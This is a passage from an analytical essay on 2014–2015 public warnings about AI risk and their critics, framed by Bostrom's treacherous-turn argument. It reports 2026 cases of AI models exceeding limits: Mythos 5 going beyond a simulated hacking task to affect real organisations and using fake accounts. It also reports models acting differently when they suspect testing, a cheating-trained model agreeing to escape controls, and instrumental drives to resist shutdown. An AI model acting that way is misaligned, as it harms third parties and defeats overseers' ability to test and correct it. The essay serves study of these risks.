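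An experiment for a United States government research programme is also mildly reassuring. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how a team used reinforcement learning to train simple agents in environments with a stand-in for an observer and rewards that favoured a treacherous turn. None of the agents developed one, although the team could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. So an incentive alone was not enough, at least in agents that presumably lacked the knowledge and foresight Carlsmith describes. The result is weaker evidence about agents that have them.

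Bostrom's side has two answers. First, the period when a machine is capable enough to try but too clumsy to succeed may be short, particularly if premise 2 is right. Second, people may learn the wrong lesson from a stumble. In Bostrom's story, there are many accidents, but engineers fix each one and become more confident. The AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might never stumble, since it has no reason to misbehave until it finds its better method.

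Events in 2026 partly support both sides. That summer, several models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's misconduct was easy to see once someone looked, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that in all of that summer's cases people took at least several days to notice, and in some cases weeks or months.

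These failures did serve as warnings. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests, and OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's decision. He argues that the method can work if developers use a failure to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they patch each symptom as it appears. Such patching may remove the clumsy machines described in the table and leave the mimics.

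### How models behave when they suspect a test

A machine can behave differently in a test only if it can recognise the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception in AI models, recalls an early experiment in which, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases, a model's output mentioned that this could be a test of whether it would abandon its goal. He saw much stronger signs of such awareness in OpenAI's later model o3, and some of the training meant to align that model at least doubled them.

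This makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might account for some of the drop.

By the end of 2026, models almost routinely considered whether they were being tested. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news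 report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that models sometimes act differently when someone is monitoring them.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure, in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 percent of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

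Recognising a test can make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) draws on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes in detail. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. Models that correctly identified the test's purpose succeeded 61 percent of the time. Those that misidentified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and so presumably treated the warnings as a trick, succeeded 23 percent of the time.

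Hsu and Arnesen stress that they matched tests to real work only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, the models behaved better in ordinary use than in the tests, which is somewhat reassuring and nearly the reverse of a treacherous turn. But their scores depended heavily on their guesses about the test, which is less reassuring. If later models guess correctly more often, their scores will rise even if their behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

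An Anthropic experiment from August 2026, described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, had a similar result. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. Like the ordinary version, the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its controls. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

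None of these experiments found a model with a lasting secret goal. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models began to reason more about grading and oversight during training meant only to make them more capable. In a LessWrong discussion, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the researchers say they found no sign of a malicious persona behind this. They say such reasoning is not harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around safeguards. There is now good evidence that models have some of the knowledge of their situation that a treacherous turn requires, but much less evidence that they have the lasting goal it also requires.

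This already causes disagreements about what a good result means. In the experiments that followed the AISI incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Bad results are easier to use, as the calculation suggested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

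One obvious remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a treacherous machine to Volkswagen, whose cars met pollution limits in official tests but not on the road, as researchers found by measuring them there. In OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, tests built from real conversations seem to make models considerably less aware that they are being tested, although Infobae reports that a model may still notice inconsistencies in the simulated parts. But unlike the cars, which polluted as soon as they were on the road, the machine in the last step of Bostrom's argument would keep behaving well in ordinary use until it had a real chance of overpowering people, and nobody can safely give it that chance as a test.

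### The nearest public remarks

Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon comes closest to this premise, followed by the Independent article's doubt about whether AI can be controlled. An engineer could accept both remarks and reply that such risks are why engineers test things. King Lear would have been a better comparison than the demon, because Lear tested his daughters' love and the two who passed later betrayed him.

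## When a warning without its argument is a bare assertion

People leave premises out of most arguments, and listeners usually don't object. The gaps in these warnings are a fault only if they left listeners with a bare assertion, a claim with no reason given and no indication of where to find one.

A speaker can argue for one claim and merely assert the next. Hawking told the BBC why machines would outstrip people, but not why the human race would then end. The claim to examine in each warning is therefore that a machine able to overpower people would harm them, since premises 4 to 6 support that claim.

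### Premises the audience can supply

Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. Lander University's *Enthymemes*, a page for logic students, describes the missing statement as "implied but not declared". Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, gives the example of the athlete Dorieus. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the prize there is a crown, so the hearer adds that premise.

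A speaker can leave a premise unstated only if it is a familiar fact. Aristotle warns that premises people don't generally accept will fail to persuade them unless the speaker proves them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* discusses an ancient argument that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no grape vines. The argument needs the premise that flute players live only where there is wine, which few hearers would think of and fewer would accept. According to the entry, Aristotle's advice to be brief does not imply that a speaker may drop premises the argument needs. Scholars disagree about whether his enthymemes always have an unstated premise, and Braet's *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric* says that answering this requires first separating the pragmatic level from the logical one.

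Hawking's BBC answer has the same logical gap for every listener, but a reader of Bostrom heard something like the argument about Dorieus, while most AI researchers heard something like the argument about the flute players.

Some listeners supplied a wrong premise for the missing argument, as several of the questions to Hawking that Tegmark reproduces show. A teacher of AI courses wrote that the media often presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI". A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science took the threat to involve a "conscious" system, and thought nobody was close to building one. A biologist thought Hawking was assuming that AI would compete for resources like a new species. Malice, consciousness and natural selection could each explain why a powerful machine would do harm, but the technical case relies on none of them. Russell had made a similar complaint on Edge in November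 2014, writing that many contributors there seemed to be answering bad arguments about spontaneous evil intent and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom. A few Reddit users and Edge contributors are not a representative sample, so it is hard to say how common the mistake was.

The teacher's question is the most revealing because it suggests that someone who worked with AI could hold part of the missing argument without recognising it as such. The teacher thought the real danger was the unpredictability of complex code, and described software as "merely (ruthlessly) trying to optimize a function that we ourselves wrote". That description covers much of premise 6, but the teacher presented it as an alternative to Hawking's position and asked whether the two could be reconciled.

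### Taking an expert's word

Much of what we know comes from other people's testimony. David Hume thought we should trust witnesses only as far as experience shows such witnesses to be reliable, whereas Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. On either view, an expert's word can justify a belief without an explanation, as a doctor's does for most patients, but the expertise has to cover the claim. John Locke had already complained about arguments that rely on a person's eminence and make disagreement seem immodest.

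Part of the Independent article passes this test. Three of its authors were physicists, whose expertise covers whether any physical law prevents matter from out-computing a brain, but not what goals a machine would have or how hard it is to choose them.

Musk is harder to classify, because whether someone counts as an expert depends partly on whom they are compared with. Miranda Vilchis, in *Expertise explained*, imagines an ordinary Chinese student whose mathematics would dazzle people in the eighth century. Musk had invested in DeepMind and discussed the subject with Bostrom, so he knew far more than most people watching CNBC, but to an AI researcher he was an investor with an opinion.

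Even real experts can be wrong about the future. Russell's Edge comment opens with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. AI researchers were experts at building systems, which does not make them good forecasters, though they were clearly worth asking. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) cites a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs this century, but thought it very difficult to predict when. Their opinion supports something close to premise 1 but gives no evidence for or against premises 4 to 6.

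Of the Independent article's four authors, Russell should have carried the most weight with other researchers. A note in the paper identified him as a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook many of them had studied. He was also well placed to know whether the article was right that little serious research on the risks existed outside a few non-profit institutes. Without him, the article would have been three physicists' opinion of a field outside their own. His name gave researchers a reason to suspect that an argument existed, but the article didn't include it, so anyone who doubted his judgement had nothing further to examine.

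Agreement among famous people also added less evidence than it seemed to. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and that a well-known person is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. One warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25 percent chance. Three independent warnings would multiply the original odds by 27 and raise the chance to 75 percent. But if all three people were repeating the same book, the listener's estimate should stay near 25 percent.

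The warnings were only partly independent of one another. Musk and Gates recommended the same book, and Gates said he agreed with Musk. Hawking's first warning came out two months before the book. But Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the four institutes their article named. This is not improper, but it makes the three less independent of one another.

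### How fame stood in for expertise

As the computer scientist Lanier (2014) described it in *The Myth Of AI*, people usually heard that a well-respected expert was worried that machines would become smart and take over and that something terrible would happen. In this description, the expert's reputation takes the place of a reason.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the pattern across the years 2014 to 2018. Galanos calls the commentators "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos traces their statements through the press and into government policy documents in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and finds an overall absence of AI experts from the debate. Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts when they make policy.

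This finding needs qualifying because Russell wrote one of the warnings and many researchers signed the open letter, so specialists were absent more from the coverage than from the events. It also depends on who counts as a specialist. Galanos's later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reserves the term for people who do the technical work of advancing AI, such as coding and calibrating software. Bostrom is an outsider by that standard too, but people can do such work for years without considering what goals a superintelligence would have.

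The specialists were not disinterested either. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, and they said that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly when they needed money from investors. A listener would have had trouble deciding whether to trust either group. People can check an argument without first deciding whom to trust, which is why leaving it out weakened the warnings of famous outsiders more than it would have weakened those of a recognised authority.

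### Recommending a book

Musk's tweet of August 2014 is not a bare assertion by the strict definition, because it recommended *Superintelligence*, which contains the missing premises. At Boao, Gates recommended the book too. Both men therefore had an argument to offer, though they left Bostrom to make it.

How well recommending a book meets the duty to give reasons depends on what it asks of the listener. When Musk tweeted, the book was not yet on sale in the United States. Neither man said what question it would answer, although a sentence on why a machine might resist its makers would have told a sceptical researcher what to look for. A busy professional who hears from someone outside the field that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons has little reason to expect a philosopher's book to change their mind. Still, the claim concerned the survival of humanity, and it is reasonable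 to ask a researcher who intends to reject it in public to read a few chapters first.

A book recommendation also helps only the people who see it. Musk didn't mention a book when he talked about "summoning the demon." Gates's Reddit answer referred readers to Musk, and anyone who looked up Musk's comments would probably have found the demon remark before the tweet recommending the book.

The endorsements helped the book. In describing its success, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* mentions Musk's tweet and Gates's recommendation, and says that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received it as a work of importance. Parfit's opinion is better evidence for premise 4 than Musk's, because the premise is partly a claim about reasons and desires, on which Parfit was an authority. However, an abstract for the talk Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, calls the book's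 data "suspicious" in terms of expertise. If this refers to surveys about when advanced AI will arrive, it weakens the timetable but not the argument about goals.

The open letter's attachment was a better pointer than either recommendation because it was far shorter than a book, came with the letter, and was written for researchers. The signatories did give their reasons here, but the letter made no claim of catastrophe, so those reasons supported a much milder statement than the ones that had alarmed people. Some readers apparently went no further than the letter. One Reddit user quoted its main sentence to Hawking and asked whether a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that Einstein was smarter than his parents.

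### Was there room for the argument?

A warning in an interview or a tweet may lack its argument because the format is short, and Aristotle advised speakers to spare a popular audience long chains of reasoning. Counting words can roughly test whether there was room for the argument.

| Text | Words | Reasons given for expecting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, Independent, May 2014 | about 520 | none, only a doubt about control |
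| Russell, Edge, November 2014, whole comment | about 650 | premises 5 and 6 |
| Russell, Edge, the two numbered points within it | 56 | premises 5 and 6 |
| Musk, answer at Boao, March 2015 | 95 | none, only a nuclear comparison |
| Hawking, Reddit, October 2015, answer citing Omohundro | 74 | premises 4 and 5 |

The Independent article had enough room to state premises 4 and 5. Its opening paragraph, about the film *Transcendence*, is 49 words long and its comparison with aliens is 45, which together is 20 more than Hawking later used to state those premises. Musk's reply at Boao, as CSER quotes it, was also longer than Hawking's.

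Russell's comment runs over the 500 words that Edge's editor had invited, but much of it is about nuclear physics and the state of AI research. His two numbered points are that a machine's utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to survive and acquire resources to succeed at its task. Readers can follow both without any technical knowledge. Premise 5 also fits Aristotle's advice, because it starts from something everyone already accepts, that a machine cannot finish a job while it is switched off.

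Tweets were limited to 140 characters in 2014, but Hawking's later sentence on Reddit about an AI whose goals do not match ours would have fitted. A newcomer could learn from it that the danger lies in the goals, though not why the goals would differ.

Word counts don't reflect how much each man could prepare. Musk was speaking live at Boao, while Hawking had time to compose his answers on Reddit and gave the same 74 words to two people. But Musk had used the spam example the previous October and could have used it again. Hawking had the strongest reason to be brief, since he produced every word slowly through his speech system. The 74 words took him as much effort per word as the BBC answer had.

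Readers can't reasonably expect all seven premises from a short answer. Russell and Hawking both left out the treacherous turn, although one more sentence would have covered it.

### Who chose the lines that spread

The speakers could also blame the press. When the AI teacher brought up talk of "evil AI", Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* is a mild example. Its headline reduces Russell to a "coauthor", and the story opens with the line that AI might be the last big event in human history. Lanier was also reacting to news reports about Hawking and Musk in his talk.

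Russell's comment went up late, at the bottom of the same Edge page. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) publicised it on 8 December, six days after Hawking's BBC interview. The notice quotes Russell's view that a warning needs no proof, only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Reporters could have found the argument that week, from a leading AI researcher, but Hawking's remark about the end of the human race became the famous one.

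Selective reporting explains why the public missed the hints that Musk and Gates did give, such as the spam example and Gates's remark to Levy about conflicting goals, but it cannot explain gaps in the original statements. The full Independent article contains no more about a machine's motives than its headline does. Musk wrote his own tweets and Gates wrote his own Reddit answer, so no interviewer or editor had cut the reasons out.

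## What AI researchers and other informed critics objected to

Many objections concerned why a machine would do harm. We would expect most of them to if the missing premises were the main reason informed people found the warnings weak. But critics also disputed claims that Hawking, Musk and Gates had stated plainly, and some raised matters that none of the seven premises covers, such as how soon the machines would arrive and whether the three men knew enough to comment.

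### Why would a machine want to hurt anyone?

The psychologist Steven Pinker put most clearly the objection that intelligence does not imply a desire for power. His was one of nearly 200 answers that Edge published in January 2015 to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" The introduction to the question quoted Hawking's remark to the BBC and mentioned Bostrom only for the word "superintelligence", according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. He thought that people who expected this were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection produced the despots and killers of one primate species, he wrote, but "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

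That last remark is close to the orthogonality thesis (premise 4), which Pinker finds reassuring and Bostrom finds worrying because they disagree about premise 5. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who quotes Pinker's answer in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), agreed that goals are independent of intelligence but replied that machines with unrelated final goals may still share instrumental ones. Someone who knew only Hawking's remark to the BBC would not have known about this argument.

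AI researchers made similar objections. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in an early 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil". He added that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience or consciousness. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Both men were rejecting the idea that a machine would wake up and turn hostile, but the technical argument for AI risk requires neither consciousness nor malice.

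Some people who questioned Hawking on Reddit in 2015 asked for the missing premise. One asked whether an AI would share living things' evolved drive to survive and reproduce and, if not, whether it would threaten anyone. The biologist who doubted that an AI would compete like a new species asked Hawking what it would be "interested" in doing, and why the threat would outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God".

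Tegmark reproduces the AI teacher's account of "The Terminator Conversation", which came up in every course. The teacher told students that the media exaggerated the danger, but students who had seen reports of Hawking's and Musk's views disagreed. The teacher now asked Hawking whether it was naive to dismiss "evil AI". Hawking answered these questions with premises 4 and 5 and the comparison to ants, none of which had appeared in his earlier warnings. It is unclear whether his answers satisfied anyone, but the questions are good evidence that informed listeners noticed what the warnings had left out.

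### Brooks and the Roomba

Rodney Brooks is a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and his former company iRobot makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In November 2014 he published an essay that appears on the robotics site Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. It seems at first to be another reply about malice. Brooks wrote of "malevolent AI", recalled films in which computers start murdering people, and called worry about intentionally evil machines "pure fear mongering".

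Brooks argued that to be evil towards people, a machine would need an intention to do something and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour. Premise 5 weakens this requirement, because a machine that takes resources people depend on need not intend them any harm. But it must still have a goal and predict what its actions will achieve, and Brooks denied that machines were close to doing either. Deep learning, the method behind the recent progress, could pick out pictures of cats without understanding what a cat is. He wrote that deep learning also did not help to give a machine "intent" or overarching goals.

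Brooks thought the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. When its sensor detects dirt rattling in its airflow, it circles the spot until the noise falls below a set level. It treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. It has no concept of a house or of its mission to clean one. Premise 5 does not apply to such a machine because it cannot think about a future in which someone has switched it off.

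His description unintentionally illustrates premise 6. The engineers wanted clean houses but gave the machine a noise threshold. The difference is harmless because a Roomba, unlike the imagined vacuum cleaner in the open letter's attachment, is not clever enough to exploit it.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, his answer to the Edge question, Brooks (2015) explained why he thought people overestimated machines. When a person labels a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy", we can assume that they could also find the baby in the picture and pick it up. A 2014 program that produced the same label could do neither, and a collage of baby parts might fool it. Brooks compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives are coming soon.

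This objection concerns how far machines were from the abilities that premises 1 and 3 require, so adding premises 4 to 7 to the warnings would not have answered it. Brooks's talk of evil suggests that he had the wrong argument in mind, but given his reasons, the right one probably would not have changed his conclusion.

Bensinger agreed with Brooks that faster computers would not produce general intelligence by themselves, but he thought Brooks had confused the risk from future general-purpose machines with the risk from existing machines. He wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world". As an example of harm without malice, he cited faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital, which made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million.

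### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered Musk and Hawking in an article in December 2014. The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduces much of it. He wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. He compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He noted that IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was not conscious and had no urge to try *Wheel of Fortune*.

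Premise 5 partly answers Etzioni's objection, because the machine in the technical case does not need to invent a final goal. Its makers give it one, and it works out only the means. But Etzioni could also have meant that people can build very intelligent machines that only answer questions. Premise 5 does not rule this out, since it applies only to machines that choose actions to pursue a goal.

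Readers of LessWrong debated this in the comments on a post by SeekingEternity (2014), in *[link] Etzioni*. One commenter argued that a simple loop of code would be enough to make a general problem solver act on its own, and that one careless instruction, such as "make the trains run on time", could then lead it to try to exterminate people. Another agreed but said that supporters of the argument had told stories about paperclips instead of rigorously demonstrating the link between intelligence and autonomy, which made it easier for Etzioni to dismiss them. If that is right, some of the argument that Hawking and Musk left out was also missing from the technical literature, so they could not have copied it from there.

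Muehlhauser pointed out in the same discussion that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, although it was not about superintelligence.

Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, also thought autonomy was the crucial point. In his Edge answer, he divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system must run experiments on the world, discover simplifications that make hard reasoning manageable, design new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and then give those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He considered only the last step dangerous, and thought engineers could prevent it by limiting a new system's resources, as they do every day when they test new devices. He acknowledged the objection that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more, but regarded this as science fiction.

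Premise 7 gives a less dramatic reason why the limits might fail. A machine that had behaved well for a long time might not have to persuade anyone, because people would trust it with more resources. They might also feel they had little choice. Joscha Bach, another contributor, expected every large company and government to be forced to use generally intelligent machines once they were feasible. Developers have since given machines much of the autonomy that Etzioni said they lacked, by letting language models run commands and carry out long tasks.

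### Objections that no missing premise answers

Brooks thought that building a machine capable of malevolence would most likely take centuries, and that even with spectacular luck the next 30 years would produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Ng suggested hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and said he did not work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni wrote that full artificial intelligence within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid striking the earth and annihilating us. If such impacts happen once every 66 million years, the time since the one that ended the dinosaurs, the chance of one in any 25 years is about 1 in 2.6 million, and Etzioni's claim implies that full AI was far less likely than that.

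These forecasts now look much too slow. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Etzioni pointing out that the programs of the day could not pass fourth-grade science tests. By 2026, language models were attempting difficult repairs to Linux and detecting when someone was testing them.

Even at the time, the evidence did not support as much confidence as Brooks expressed. He cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that people tended to predict its arrival in 15 to 25 years. He concluded that nobody knew when it would arrive. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, commented that it was odd to say this and then state confidently that human-level AI was too distant to worry about.

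None of the seven premises includes a date, so the missing premises could not have refuted these forecasts. Premise 6 is relevant only to whether waiting is safe. Bensinger wrote that it would be little comfort to learn that general-purpose AI was 200 years away if a safe version would take 250. Ng's comparison also assumes that people on Mars could deal with overcrowding when it happened. People might not get a second chance with a machine that could overpower them. His more modest point, that he did not know how to work productively on such a distant problem, fairly explains how he chose to spend his time. Fortune (2016) reported that he said in March 2016 that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

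Littman had a more technical objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that he tested the idea against Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, and against the fact that some problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete. Every known method of solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows explosively with their size. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster can only handle problems about 20 units larger, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

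Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, also accused Good of treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

In Bostrom's terms, both men were saying that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, rises steeply. This is a reasonable doubt about premise 2 but a weaker objection to premise 3, because people face the same hard problems and a machine would only have to handle them better. Hawking had stated both premises, so neither critic was responding to something he had left out.

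Some critics objected that the speakers were not AI experts. Brooks complained of high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". Polhemus reports that the writer Ramez Naam sought the opinions of Littman and three other researchers because Musk, Hawking and Gates lacked expertise in the field. The speakers' credentials would have mattered less if they had argued their case more fully, though the complaint would still have been true.

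Critics also worried about the effects of alarm. Etzioni feared it could lead people to restrict AI and lose advances that might save lives. Littman (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*, blamed the open letter for a new round of "harrowing headlines" and wrote that fear must not guide research. The letter was mild enough for Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz to sign, and signing it did not commit them to the technical case. According to Emerj, Adam Elkus thought Musk's talk of summoning demons was not a productive way to discuss technology. A Slate article excerpted in Subrealism's *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014) predicted that such talk would deepen the "learned helplessness" many people feel about computers.

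### How much the omissions could explain

The table sorts these objections by whether stating a premise missing from the main warnings would have answered them. It leaves out the AI teacher, who mostly asked for clarification.

| Objection | Who raised it | Missing premise that answers it | Could the omission explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have no malice or wish to take over | Brooks, Ng, Littman, Pinker, the biologist | 5 | yes |
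| Machines are not conscious | Etzioni, Ng | 5 | yes |
| Intelligence is not autonomy | Etzioni | 5, in part | partly |
| Engineers can limit a machine's resources | Dietterich | 7, in part | partly |
| Machines do not understand the world | Brooks | none | no |
| The danger is too far off | Brooks, Etzioni, Ng | none | no |
| More intelligence runs into limits | Littman, Norvig | none | no |
| The people giving the warnings do not work in AI | Brooks, Naam | none | no |
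| Alarm could hold back useful research | Etzioni, Littman | none | no |

Counting each critic once for each objection gives 19 entries. The omissions could fully explain seven of them (37 percent), or nine (47 percent) if we include the two partial cases. The critics are not a representative sample, and someone else might divide their objections differently, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of between a third and a half.

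The share is smaller if we count only critics who might have dropped their opposition altogether. Only Pinker and the biologist relied entirely on objections that premise 5 answers, and neither was an AI researcher. Each of the six AI researchers had at least one objection that the missing premises would not have fully answered. The omissions may therefore explain much of what researchers wrote about evil machines, but not why they were unconvinced.

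In January 2015, Bensinger thought that most people would learn from the coverage that Hawking found AI scary, but not his reasons. He added that many researchers were hearing the arguments only indirectly or had seen nothing but "melodramatic headlines and tweets". But he also blamed commentators, who seemed more interested in echoing or dismissing Musk than in looking at the Bostrom book that Musk had cited.

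Responding in *Apocalyptomania* to a speech Musk gave in 2017, the philosopher Don Howard complained that the argument is "rarely spelled out in detail". He then filled in the details with machines that decide to treat people as pets, as expendable or as a threat.

### Critics who had read Bostrom

*Superintelligence* sets out all seven premises, so an omission cannot explain its reviewers' disagreement. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed it in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, accepted that a computer can fly planes or win at chess without being conscious. But he argued that if the worry is "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, and it cannot be real without consciousness. He wrote that computers literally have no motivation or agency.

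In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what a machine does. He cited Omohundro's drives as one source of danger that involves no malice. Bensinger's reply used Searle's own example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle denied that it literally played chess. Bensinger argued that someone trapped on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls, would care how good the program was at winning, not whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

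Bostrom had written in the book that his definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness. Searle had access to premise 5 and still answered an argument about malice, which suggests that some of the critics in the table would have done the same even with access to it. The estimate of how much the omissions could explain is therefore probably too high.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis accepted that the machine in Bostrom's argument needs no malice and might seize the world's resources just to prove a theorem, but he objected to other steps. He argued that Bostrom's equations treat intelligence as a single quantity, although nobody knows how brain size or speed relates to it. Greater intelligence might also bring little extra power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to people to be roughly that of people to mice, but Davis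 asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He also wrote that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same work in ten times the time.

In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bensinger called Davis's critique one of the more substantive he had seen. He replied that saving time is what matters, since an artificial scientist that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But he conceded that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the machine would have to wait for one. The benefit of speed therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking, and neither man could measure that.

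Davis also proposed an off switch that the machine could not reach, such as an internal device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade on a signal. This would be useful against a clumsy machine, but someone has to decide to send the signal, and nobody would have a reason to if the machine behaved well until it was strong. Davis did not discuss this difficulty, although the book has a chapter on the treacherous turn. A grenade inside a robot would also not destroy copies of its software elsewhere. Still, Davis had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, because a foolish or malicious person might build a machine that controlled its own switch.

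TRANSCEND Media Service's *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reprints a harsher review by Edward Moore Geist, a historian who held a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford. Geist agreed with Bostrom that consciousness is largely irrelevant to the danger, but he rejected the intelligence explosion on historical grounds. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to reason about any problem, and tried to make it improve itself. It did badly at practical problems. Researchers concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge rather than its method of reasoning, and later found that using more knowledge can take exponentially more time. Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining its own reasoning.

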